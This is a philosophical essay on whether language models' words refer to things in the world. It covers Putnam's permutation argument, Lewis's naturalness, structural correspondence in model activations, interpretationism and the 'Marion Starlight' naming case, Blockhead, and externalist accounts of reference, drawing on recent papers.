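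In the example, the predicates favor the ordinary scheme, but the names don't, because Kyoto is as natural a thing as Paris. On the ordinary scheme, "is a capital" applies to the capitals, but on the permuted scheme it applies to Kyoto and to every capital except Cairo. That class is gerrymandered, which counts against the permuted scheme whatever vocabulary the interpreter has.

This reply requires a substantial metaphysical commitment. Van Fraassen, in *Putnam's Paradox*, notes that Lewis must accept both that classes are real and that they divide into natural and arbitrary ones. Even if we accept this, we can't assume that the ordinary scheme will always be more natural than its rivals when all the predicates are far from fundamental. Being a capital, for example, is a legal status, and a definition of it in terms of the fundamental properties of physics would be enormously long. Williams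 argues that the proposal is well motivated rather than ad hoc, but that it has severe limitations.

### Causes and "just more theory"

A simpler way to exclude the permuted scheme is to require that a name refer to the thing at the causal source of its use. People's use of "Paris" goes back to dealings with Paris, not Kyoto, so the permuted scheme would fail this requirement.

Putnam answered that this requirement is "just more theory". We have to state it in words, and those words need interpreting like any others. Suppose we add "Paris is the source of our use of 'Paris'" to our total theory. The recipe reinterprets "is the source of" to compensate for the new referent of "Paris", so the sentence is true on the permuted scheme too. The same happens with any other constraint we add.

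Lewis, developing a point from the philosopher Michael Devitt, replied that this misunderstands what a constraint is. A scheme must conform to the constraint itself, not just make a description of the constraint true. If a building code requires fireproof doors, the owner can't comply by reinterpreting the word "fireproof" on a sign. Similarly, if real causal connections determine reference, the permuted scheme is wrong even if it makes every sentence about causation true.

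Putnam can keep asking how the words "causal connection" got their referent, and nobody can answer without using more words. Lewis thought this showed only that the rules of debate favour the sceptic: "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another." He also saw, and rejected, a deeper and tempting idea behind Putnam's answer, that we decide how our words refer and so any constraint on reference holds because we have stipulated it. The constraint would then be more theory, since our stipulations are things we say or think. Lewis concluded that what we say and think does not determine how reference works.

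This seems to me the right diagnosis of Putnam's argument, but it doesn't establish that a causal constraint is the correct one.

Lewis appealed to naturalness because he thought causal theories sometimes give the wrong answer. A word's history also contains many things besides its referent, so a causal theory has to explain why "water" refers to water and not to the oxygen in it. Ostertag (2025) argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a term's history does not generally ground its reference.

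### Looking inside the model

Suppose a vector appears in a model's activations whenever the model discusses Paris, and altering the vector changes what the model outputs about Paris. The natural reference scheme assigns Paris to this vector. The permutation that works for words also works for vectors, so another scheme can assign it Kyoto and shift what every other vector stands for in the same way. Both schemes fit the same activations, parameters and effects on the output, so no further measurement of the network can favour one of them, and the same is true of measurements of human brains.

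Internal evidence can decide between reference schemes only given a principle that links internal states to things in the world. One possible principle is that a state stands for whatever it carries information about. If so, the vector stands for Paris because of how it is connected to Paris, and researchers have to study the network to find out whether that connection exists. Lewis's rejoinder applies here too. The principle has to be true of the model, but the model doesn't have to be able to state it.

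Without such a principle, internal evidence can at most show how many referents a word has. If "Paris" produces different activations in the sentences about the Texas bus and the French train, and these lead to different answers, the model is probably treating the two uses as names for different places. A permuted scheme also assigns the two uses different places, but it picks a different pair.

The principle can't depend on the exact numbers in the activations either. *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough* (2024) shows that infinitely many networks can compute the same function with completely different activations. Rescaling individual neurons and adjusting the rest of the network to cancel the effect produces such networks. It would be strange if such rescaling changed what a word referred to. A plausible principle will appeal to something that rescaling doesn't change, such as what a state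 responds to and what effects it has.

### Newman's objection to shared structure

Perhaps the link between a model and the world is structural. A map represents a country partly because distances on the map match distances on the ground, and the geometry of a model's activations might match the world in a similar way.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for this kind of proposal in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's theory that we know only the structure of the external world. Lewis credits Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument. Suppose a model has three vectors, a, b and c, and a is close to b but not to c. We claim that three things in the world stand in a relation with the same structure. If any relation is allowed, any three things satisfy this claim. For example, we can pair three teaspoons with the vectors and define a relation that holds only between the first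 two spoons. So we learn from the claim only that at least three things exist.

Claims about the geometry of language models usually involve more than this. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a study in which Abdou and colleagues compared the activations for colour words in three models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with a standard map of how people perceive colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark decoded places and dates from activations in other models.

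Søgaard argues that Newman's objection doesn't apply to such findings. Researchers compare vectors using a fixed measure, the cosine of the angle between them, rather than inventing a relation to suit their conclusion. The relations in the world are also recognisable, such as distance in space or time. This does answer the charge of triviality. The distances between Paris, Kyoto and Cairo all differ, so if vectors have to match ordinary distances, swapping the cities will spoil the match.

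But it answers the charge by restricting which relations count, and that restriction needs a justification. If f permutes the cities, one could pair the vectors with the permuted cities and use a permuted relation, "distance*", which holds between f(x) and f(y) when ordinary distance holds between x and y. The match would be just as good. Fixing the measure inside the model doesn't rule this out, because distance* is a relation between cities. Søgaard needs either something like Lewis's naturalness or a fact about the model's connection to space to justify choosing ordinary distance. Søgaard also points out that the match is at best a *homomorphism*, a looser match that can map several things to one, but this doesn't help against Newman's objection, since looser matches are easier to find.

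Iwan Williams argues that whether a correspondence helps to fix content depends on how the system uses the structure. The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and its success must depend on their matching the external ones. Distances between points in a frog's neural activity might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but that match wouldn't explain anything the frog does successfully.

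Human writing about colours has statistical patterns that partly mirror the colours themselves. A language model could therefore succeed by matching the patterns in the writing, and match the colours only as a side effect. Søgaard thinks that models already meet the requirement, citing studies in which models with a closer structural match performed better. But a model that matches the world more closely may also match the text more closely, so this correlation doesn't establish which match explains its success.

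### Two arguments about text and rules

Two papers from 2026 approach the limits of text and use with mathematics and experiments. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, ask how often a listener who has only an utterance can recover what the speaker meant. If two meanings are equally likely given the words, nobody can guess correctly more than half the time. Cheng and Cotterell generalise this using Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. When there is a finite set of possible meanings, the probability p of a correct guess obeys:

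p ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − H₂(p)) / log(|M| − 1)

H(M|U) is the uncertainty about the meaning M that remains once the listener has the utterance U. H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is correct, and |M| is the number of possible meanings. Context could resolve only part of H(M|U). The limit comes from the utterance, so training cannot raise it.

One experiment tested six models on about 905,000 short utterances from Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which left out a pronoun. A small network trained to identify the intended pronoun from each model's activations stayed below the theoretical accuracy ceiling of roughly 93%. It did not do much better than the 85% achieved by reading off the pronoun when it is there and otherwise guessing "I".

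The mathematics is sound, but it establishes less than the title suggests. The limit applies to an utterance without its context, and Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as context. A chatbot that has the whole conversation therefore has some of the missing context, and a person who saw only the utterance would face the same limit. The theorem also does not bear on the permutation argument. Cheng and Cotterell start with a known list of meanings and ask which one the speaker intended. Permuting the meanings on that list would leave every quantity in the formula unchanged, so even a listener who always guessed correctly would not settle the choice between reference schemes.

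Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, start from a different sceptical argument, which Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and when someone asks for 68 plus 57, you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All your past answers fit both rules. This differs from the permutation argument because plus and quus give different answers to some sums, whereas permuted schemes give every sentence the same truth value. Still, any finite record of sums fits infinitely many such rules.

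Barman and colleagues tested whether ten models could form general rules and apply them to new cases. In one test, they gave the models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit. The best-performing model they report, Qwen3-32B, got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums. It had carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit answers. In another test, it solved 91.6% of a set of school mathematics problems directly. When it had to derive a formula from one problem and apply it to a matching problem, it succeeded 86.9% of the time, but only 43.5% of the time when the numbers were much larger.

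These results are good evidence that a correct answer doesn't show that a model followed the rule it was given, but weaker evidence about what its words mean. People also make mistakes in 35-digit sums, and we say that they added badly, not that they meant something else by "plus". We can count an answer as a mistake only if we have already decided which rule the word stands for. A perfect score wouldn't satisfy Kripke's sceptic either, since it would only make the finite record longer. Barman and colleagues accept that success on a finite test can't establish that a model has acquired a rule. They also reject appealing to the model's dispositions, because the sceptic can ask what makes something a disposition to add and not to quadd. Kripke himself answered that a community's practice of correcting its members determines which answers count as right.

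## Attributing reference by interpreting behaviour

Interpretationism is the view that a system has a given meaning or attitude if and only if the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes that meaning or attitude to it. The view covers the reference of words and *attitudes* such as beliefs, desires and intentions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) counts both Davidson and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett as interpretationists. For both, having certain beliefs and desires consists in behaving in a way that can be understood as rational given those beliefs and desires.

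Interpretationists and instrumentalists both care about which interpretation works best, so their views are easy to confuse. Suppose the best interpretation of a chatbot includes the statement that its word "Paris" refers to Paris. An instrumentalist treats this statement only as a device for deriving truth conditions, while an interpretationist holds that it is true because it is part of the best interpretation.

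For an interpretationist, the best interpretation is the one that best predicts behaviour, even if another is more popular. Some users of ELIZA, a chat program from the 1960s, felt that it understood them. But ELIZA mostly rearranged the user's own words according to a short list of rules. Someone who knows the rules can predict its replies, including its blunders, better than someone who credits it with understanding. The interpretationist therefore says that those users were wrong.

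### Dennett's patterns and Lewis's Karl

Dennett observed that one could in principle predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but its opponent predicts them by assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and will play rationally. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*, and *AI Wellbeing* quotes his claim that anything whose behaviour it predicts well "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He later argued that the stance works because it picks up real patterns, and he counted a pattern as real if it lets someone describe the data more briefly than by listing them. For example, writing out a million alternating 0s and 1s takes a million bits, while the rule takes a few words. If one digit in a hundred is wrong, one can give the rule and list the positions of the 10,000 exceptions, at about 20 bits each. That takes about 200,000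 bits, which is still far fewer than a million, so the pattern is still real. Similarly, beliefs and desires could be a real pattern in a model's output even if the model sometimes contradicts itself.

Lewis gave the interpreter more evidence than Davidson, who allowed only behaviour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) recounts Lewis's thought experiment about a man called Karl. The interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl, including the facts about his brain, and has to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis required the solution to make Karl largely rational and to give him beliefs that suit his experience. Chalmers notes that Robert Williams later combined interpretationism with teleosemantics. On this mixed view, perceptual states represent what evolution or learning selected them to carry information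 about, and interpretation settles the content of thought.

None of these versions avoids the permutation argument by itself. But people on both sides of the dispute about language models mostly assume the ordinary reference scheme, and disagree about whether the models' behaviour supports attributing beliefs and intentions to them at all.

### A new name for Robespierre

Intentions matter to reference because, on a standard account, someone who introduces a new name has to intend it to stand for something. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, build an argument on this. Their target is a view they call *bibliotechnism*, which they develop from the work of the psychologist Alison Gopnik. On this view, a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. It passes on what people have written and has no beliefs,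 desires or intentions of its own. Their argument comes to this:

1. If a language model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, its words can refer only by inheriting reference from people.
2. Language models can coin new names that refer.
3. Inheritance explains this badly.
4. Beliefs and intentions in the model would explain it well.
5. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if they explain its behaviour well.

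They conclude that coining names is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

Premise 1 doesn't apply to most of a model's output. If a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, though nobody meant to copy it. A new sentence needs more than copied words to be meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that picks words at random from human writing. Each word inherits its meaning, but if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the string as a whole would be meaningless because its arrangement was a fluke. By contrast, a program that takes a whole human sentence and swaps in another name might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. Lederman and Mahowald think that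 language models similarly preserve the intelligibility of their training text. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So a bibliotechnist can explain how even a new sentence is meaningful.

For premise 2, they asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and state facts about them under the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction of 1794. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though the training text very probably contained no such use of it for the model to copy.

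Lederman and Mahowald also propose asking a model to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and then describe the picture using those names. Nobody could have referred to the parts before the model drew them, because they didn't exist. They expected models to manage this but did not test it systematically.

### Borrowed intentions

A bibliotechnist who accepts that "Marion Starlight" refers has to find a human intention behind it. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places to look:

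- *The people who rated the model's answers in training.* Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that models without this training could do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
- *The model's creators.* A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and the reading is still about that temperature because its makers intended all its readings to work that way. But suppose that one team builds a model as a chatbot and another builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning.
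- *The user.* She may intend the new name to stand for whoever best fits the description. But if a random process happened to generate the same prompt, the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre.
- *The reader.* Perhaps words mean what readers would take them to mean. But then a sentence that the wind traced in sand would mean the same as one that a person wrote there.

Lederman and Mahowald think the appeal to readers is the bibliotechnist's most promising option. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a proposal closer to the appeal to creators. It denies that a model's names connect to human chains of communication, but argues that the model's outputs can still be meaningful and true or false, and proposes design intention as the source of their meaning.

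The description might also fix the referent. Words like "Committee of Public Safety" inherit their reference, so "Marion Starlight" could refer to whoever the description fits. But the description fits poorly, because the abbé Sieyès, who wrote the famous pamphlet on behalf of the third estate, outlived the Revolution by decades. Names also don't generally refer to whoever fits what people say with them. When the student Luke said something false about Peano, he still referred to Peano. Something has to make this description fix the name's referent, as a person's intention does when she coins a name.

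Premise 4 depends on whether attributing an intention to the model explains its behaviour. For Lederman and Mahowald, a good explanation is simple and makes accurate predictions across many circumstances, including ones that never arise. The hypothesis that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre predicts how it will answer further questions about her. One could test this by stopping the conversation after the description and having the model reveal the person in a hundred separate runs. If it names Robespierre every time, the results support the hypothesis. If it names Robespierre in sixty runs and his ally Saint-Just, who died with him, in forty, the model had probably not settled on anyone when it coined the name.

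Even if the hypothesis does well, premise 5 limits how much its success should raise anyone's confidence that models have intentions. Suppose a reader is 30% confident in interpretationism. She thinks that if it is true, success at naming raises the probability that models have intentions from 40% to 60%. If it is false, she thinks the probability is 10% whether or not models succeed at naming. Her overall probability then rises from 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19 to 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that the case is evidence of this kind, though they add that some rival theories of belief would also count it as evidence.

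The link between meaning and intention can also support the opposite conclusion. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's outputs have no literal meaning because that would require certain intentions, which models cannot plausibly have. A more moderate sceptic could accept that the words a model copies inherit their reference, and deny only that "Marion Starlight" refers. Readers would then learn about Robespierre from the description, and the name would be an empty label that helps them keep track of that description. This view is easier to accept than the claim that all of ChatGPT's output is meaningless, and the Robespierre example alone doesn't rule it out.

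### An agent that names its own program

The Robespierre example has another weakness. Nearly all a chatbot does is produce words, so an interpreter must already take most of those words to refer before the chatbot's behaviour can show that it has Robespierre in mind. Davidson's speakers also do things like board trains and pick up umbrellas, which gives an interpreter evidence besides their words.

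Agents, which are language models that can run programs and edit files, give the interpreter more evidence. In a constructed example, a user asks an agent to tidy a table of train tickets. The agent writes a small program to delete duplicate rows, names it "Magpie" and saves it in a file. An hour later, the agent writes that Magpie wrongly deletes tickets with no date. It then opens the right file, corrects the fault and runs the program again.

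Copying people's established use of "magpie" would give the wrong referent, a bird instead of the program. The computer's directory links the name to a file, but that isn't the only reason the name works. The agent could rename the file "clean", go on calling the program Magpie in its notes, and still open the right file when the user reports a fault in Magpie. The single hypothesis that the agent uses "Magpie" for that program predicts both what it writes in its notes and which file it opens. It also predicts that the agent will ignore an unrelated file that someone else saves as "magpie".

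A bibliotechnist can answer that the agent's notes and the transcript simply make certain commands likely to follow the word "Magpie". This is true, and an interpretationist can agree. On her view, any process that makes the right actions follow the word in a wide enough range of circumstances is enough for the intention. The two disagree about what it takes to have an intention, and more examples of successful naming won't settle that.

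### What to do about Blockhead

Block designed Blockhead, a machine with a stored reply to everything, to refute the idea that behaviour is enough for intelligence. At each turn, it finds a conversation on its list that begins with everything said so far, and prints the next line. Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster. If the questioner has 1,000 possible remarks at each of twenty turns, the list needs about 10⁶⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the Earth.

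Blockhead would also coin "Marion Starlight", answer questions about her and reveal that she is Robespierre. It behaves the same as a system that reasons its way to each reply. So if behaviour alone determines which interpretation is best, either both systems intend the name to refer to Robespierre or neither does.

An interpretationist can't exclude Blockhead in the way she excluded ELIZA, by pointing to a better explanation of what it does. ELIZA's rules are short, and she can use them to predict blunders that no competent speaker would make. Blockhead doesn't make those blunders, and predicting its replies from its list would mean searching 10⁶⁰ entries. Attributing beliefs and intentions to it yields the same predictions with far less work. By Dennett's standard, the pattern in its behaviour is as real as the pattern in a person's.

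She could accept that Blockhead has intentions and add that nobody could build it. But interpretationism is a claim about what it is to have an intention, so a merely possible machine can still be a counterexample.

A better reply is for her to ask where the list came from. A programmer wrote the passage about Marion Starlight with Robespierre in mind and coined the name, and Blockhead inherits its reference as a photocopy does. She can then explain how the name refers without crediting Blockhead with intentions. If the list had come about by pure chance, the passage would be like writing that the wind left in sand. Nobody wrote GPT-4's passage in advance, so this reply doesn't apply to it. On this reply, the best interpretation must explain how a system came to behave as it does, as well as predict what it will do. That makes the system's history relevant, but still leaves open what kind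 of internal processing it needs.

She could instead add a requirement about processing, for example that a system must work out its replies from reusable parts rather than retrieve them whole. She would then concede something to mechanistic grounding, since internal processing would be part of what makes a word refer.

This concession is limited, because the requirement only determines whether a system can be interpreted at all. The system's behaviour still determines what its words refer to, so nobody would need to find a state inside the model that stands for Robespierre. We can also tell that a real model isn't Blockhead without looking inside it, because no computer could store Blockhead's list. The model could still have memorised its answers to some common questions, and only those answers would need a closer look.

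### Evidence from behaviour and evidence from inside

Chalmers gives internal evidence a much larger role. The project he calls *propositional interpretability* aims to explain an AI system by its attitudes to propositions, such as the belief that Paris is foggy or the goal of getting to Paris. In his version of Lewis's problem for computers, the interpreter has to work out the system's attitudes from its structure, parameters, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings.

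Chalmers argues that it isn't enough to find out which concepts are active. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or be aiming to cause one. He therefore proposes *thought logging*, in which a second system would record the first one's attitudes over time. For the naming game, an ideal log might contain the entry "Intention: use 'Marion Starlight' for Robespierre". If accurate, this entry would show that the model had settled on Robespierre before anyone asked. Nobody can yet produce such a log reliably, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

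Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and such a model might write down "Robespierre" at that stage. Chalmers warns that written reasoning often misreports the process behind an answer. But the note could also keep the model's later answers consistent if the model can still read it when the user starts guessing, just as a name written on a slip of paper could for a person playing the game.

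Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also investigate both internal representations and dispositions to act. They point out that researchers have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but have perfect access to the models' internals. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that this access will settle as much as one might expect. They distinguish believing something from accepting it. A lawyer may accept, for the length of a trial, that her client is innocent without believing it. Both states can guide what she says in court, so an internal state that represents the client as innocent could be either. We can tell which it is only by changing the evidence or the stakes and watching what she does. Friedman and Duede argue that current methods of reading a model's activations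 are too coarse to draw this distinction.

Their objection is stronger against internal evidence about belief than about reference. If a model accepts for the sake of a story that Paris is in Japan, the story is still about Paris, just as it would be if the model believed this. So internal evidence that can't distinguish belief from acceptance may still help to show which city the story is about. But here too Chalmers adds that, on the most popular theories, what a state is about depends partly on the system's surroundings, so the interpreter also needs facts about the world outside the network.

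An interpretationist can consistently use internal evidence. Lewis counted the facts about Karl's brain among those an interpretation must fit. But someone who follows Lewis can't claim that interpretation makes mechanisms irrelevant, because a change in the model's internals could change which interpretation is best even if its behaviour stayed the same. Only Davidson's restriction to behaviour rules this out, and that restriction also makes Blockhead hard to exclude.

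Behavioural evidence also leaves open whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, a question Chalmers calls tricky. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that people converse for reasons. We ask questions because we want to know something and believe that the hearer may know the answer. A language model, by contrast, begins its training with the sole task of predicting words. An interpreter could credit ChatGPT with a single desire, to continue the text plausibly. That hypothesis is simple, but it predicts very little until someone specifies which continuations are plausible. For "Marion Starlight", the easiest way to specify them is to mention Robespierre. In the Magpie case, the interpreter would also need to explain why plausible text keeps leading to the right file.

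### Weights, conversation or character

An interpretation also needs a subject. "The model intends the name for Robespierre" could be about the model's *weights* (the learned parameters that all its conversations share), one conversation, or the character that speaks in it. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) survey these options in *Where is the Mind?* and report that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist approach in a manuscript called *What Does ChatGPT Want?*. For Goldstein and Lederman, the right subject is whatever we can predict successfully by attributing to it a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. They agree with Chalmers that the weights fail this test, because the same weights produce very different behaviour in different conversations.

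The naming game supports them, because in a fresh conversation the same model would have no information about who Marion Starlight was supposed to be. The intention, if there is one, belongs to the conversation in which the name arose. But a single conversation can run on several computers, and sometimes on different models. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, therefore identifies the speaker with a virtual entity tied to the *thread* of a conversation's memory. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the *virtual instance*, which is a single model running in a single conversation, on whatever hardware.

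If a different model takes over halfway through the Magpie session, "Magpie" still refers to the same program on both the thread view and the virtual-instance view, but for different reasons. On the thread view, the agent that named the program is still using its own name for it. On the virtual-instance view, a new agent has picked up the name from its predecessor's notes, as people pick up names from each other.

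Beckmann and Butlin defend their choice with facts about mechanism. The philosopher Jonathan Birch had objected that only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little to make a lasting subject. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also carries forward information that the model computed at earlier tokens. They calculate that the open model Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 attention connections when it makes its prediction at token 101, since 8 heads in each of 80 layers reach back to 100 earlier positions. They thus use the model's internals to decide whose behaviour an interpreter should interpret, before asking what its words refer to.

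The remaining candidate is the character. Developers train most chatbots to speak as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can shift one into a very different *persona* with different apparent beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the idea that such a shift replaces one mind with another. They also consider the view that a persona is a single mind across all the conversations in which the model adopts it. One difficulty is that such a mind could believe something in one conversation while denying it in another. It could also use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre in one conversation and for Marie Curie in another. A person who knows two Toms can usually tell which one they mean, but nothing in either conversation would reveal that the name had another use. Beckmann and Butlin think such a divided mind is no stranger than a person whose beliefs change over time. They add that this view requires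 personas to form discrete regions in the model's activations, which researchers have yet to establish.

The choice of subject matters little for inherited names, since "Paris" refers to the same city whether a conversation, a thread or a persona produces it. It matters a great deal for "I", which normally refers to whoever is speaking. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training on five accounts of what a model's "I" picks out, among them its weights, the current instance and its whole family of models, to test whether changing what a model says about itself also changes its behavioural tendencies. A change in the statements alone wouldn't settle what "I" refers to, since a man who says "I am Napoleon" still refers to himself. But if a model that claimed to be its whole family also began to act consistently on the family's behalf, an interpretationist would have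 some reason to conclude that its "I" refers to the family.

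## Reference inherited from the history of words

An interpretationist has to work out what a chatbot believes and intends before she can say what its words refer to. *Externalists* may be able to skip this step, because they think that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker, such as the history of the word's use. People have used the name "Paris" for the city for centuries, and language models got the word from them. Perhaps that is enough for a model's "Paris" to refer to the city, whatever happens inside the model and however anyone interprets it.

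### Names passed from link to link

Externalists developed their view in opposition to *descriptivism*, which philosophers usually trace to Frege and Bertrand Russell. According to descriptivism, competent speakers associate a description with each name, and the name refers to whatever fits the description. They might associate "Aristotle" with "the pupil of Plato who taught Alexander the Great", for example. To refer to something by name, a speaker would then need to know something that singles it out.

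Kripke objected that people often refer to things they know almost nothing about, or are wrong about. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, gives an example in Kripke's style. Martha has lived for years with an isolated people in the South Pacific and has never heard of Barack Obama. Then a conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. She can now ask whether this is true, who Obama is and whether he is still alive. Her questions are about Obama, although the only thing she has heard about him is false. Similarly, the student Luke refers to Peano, although his only belief about Peano fits Gödel instead.

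A descriptivist might answer that Luke at least knows that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen, following Kripke, imagine instead that everyone at the time called both Peano and Gödel "Georg Kreisel", and that later writers gave them the names we use. Luke's "Peano" would still refer to Peano. Some philosophers still defend descriptivism with more careful descriptions, such as "the person that the writer of this article meant by 'Peano'", but that description already depends on someone else's use of the name.

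Kripke proposed that reference works in two stages. First, someone fixes what a name refers to in a "baptism", by pointing to the thing or describing it, as when parents name a baby. Then other people pick up the name and pass it on. A man in a marketplace may have heard of the physicist Richard Feynman without remembering who mentioned him or being able to tell him apart from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist. He still refers to Feynman when he uses the name, because a chain of communication runs from Feynman to him.

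Kripke added that, at each link in the chain, whoever receives the name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, your "Napoleon" refers to the aardvark, not the emperor. This requirement of a *deferential intention* is the main point of dispute about language models.

Putnam made a similar case for words like "water". He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ. Nobody could tell XYZ from water without modern chemistry. Before anyone knew any chemistry, speakers on both planets had the same beliefs about the liquid they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. If a traveller from Earth had called a glass of XYZ "water", she would have been wrong. The difference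 in reference can't come from what the speakers believed, so Putnam concluded that it comes from the liquid around them.

Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If such a person points to an elm and says "This is a beech", he says something false, so his "beech" must refer to beeches. According to Putnam, it does so partly because the speaker defers to people who know the difference.

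### Training text with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen use these cases against the argument from form. They agree that form alone doesn't fix reference. But people have used the strings in a model's training text to refer to things, and this history can matter even if the model has no access to it. Luke wrongly thinks the history of his word "Peano" leads back to the person who proved incompleteness, but that history still determines what he refers to. Suppose a model trained on the article Luke read writes "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". If the right kind of chain connects it to Peano, the model has written something false about him.

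Mandelkern and Linzen treat the fact that chatbots take part in conversations in ordinary ways as initial evidence, not proof, that the chain is of the right kind. It makes chatbots look more like Luke than like ants that happen to trace a sentence in the sand. They also consider requiring a speaker to draw some of the usual inferences from a word, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". This should be one of the easier requirements for language models to meet, because it concerns connections between words.

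Mandelkern and Linzen's last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. In time he writes messages like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that Izzy has joined our speech community and is referring to Peano. The example is a convincing argument that people can refer to things they have had no sensory contact with. It is less helpful on whether reference requires intentions, because Izzy has a human brain and presumably wants to get out.

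### Water, XYZ and oxygen

*Naive externalism* is Ostertag's name for the view that a word's history alone makes it refer to what it does. His objection starts from a theory of explanation. When we ask why something happened, we usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, and a good answer names a difference between the two. For instance, only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and only about one in ten of them do. John's untreated syphilis explains why he developed paresis when someone without syphilis did not, but it doesn't explain why he developed it when another untreated patient did not.

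History can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, because H₂O played a part in the history of the word and XYZ did not. But it can't explain in the same way why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Every sample of H₂O contains oxygen, so oxygen played a part in the history too. Ostertag tries four repairs on the externalist's behalf:

1. *The use of "water" traces back to H₂O.* It traces back to oxygen as well. Adding a baptism doesn't help, because anyone who baptised a sample of H₂O was also in the presence of oxygen.
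2. *Speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" in the presence of H₂O.* Whenever they do so, they are also in the presence of oxygen.
3. *Chemists use "water" only in the presence of pure H₂O.* This would be a real difference, because they don't use the word only in the presence of pure oxygen. But it is false. Chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water, which is impure.
4. *Chemists use "water" only in the presence of pure H₂O when they are communicating as scientists.* Ordinary speakers would then have to defer to just these uses. A naive externalist can't easily explain how they manage it, having given up any appeal to their beliefs and abilities.

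The fourth repair has another problem, which Ostertag takes from the philosopher of chemistry Michael Weisberg. A chemist who asks for more warm water to keep a reaction at a steady temperature will accept a normal mixture of isotopes. If she is running an experiment sensitive to isotopes, she means something stricter by "water". So even scientific usage of "water" doesn't pick out a single substance.

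This is a good objection to naive externalism as a theory of how words first get their referents. Kripke's own account can answer it, but the answer brings speakers' thoughts back in. Kripke imagined people introducing "gold" as the name of the substance that almost all the items in a sample are made of. Similarly, if people introduced "water" for the liquid in a river, they excluded oxygen by thinking of the sample as a liquid.

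The objection is much weaker against the claim that language models borrow reference from people. Something about human practice makes "water" refer to H₂O and not oxygen, even if philosophers disagree about what it is. The word already refers to H₂O when a model encounters it, so the model could inherit that reference just as Luke inherits "Peano". Ostertag's conclusion doesn't rule this out. He accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if the model could have referential intentions, or if reference didn't require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

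### Does a model need to intend anything?

Mandelkern and Linzen agree that Luke may need some intention to refer to Peano, but at most an implicit intention to go along with his community's use of the name. He doesn't need to intend "Peano" to stand for whoever fits his beliefs. We readily attribute that implicit intention to young children, who couldn't explain what reference is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models can have it.

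Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model's outputs are meaningless because literal meaning requires the right intentions, which the model can't have. To support the claim that meaning requires these intentions, they describe a case in which Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to mean that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If that judgment is correct, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

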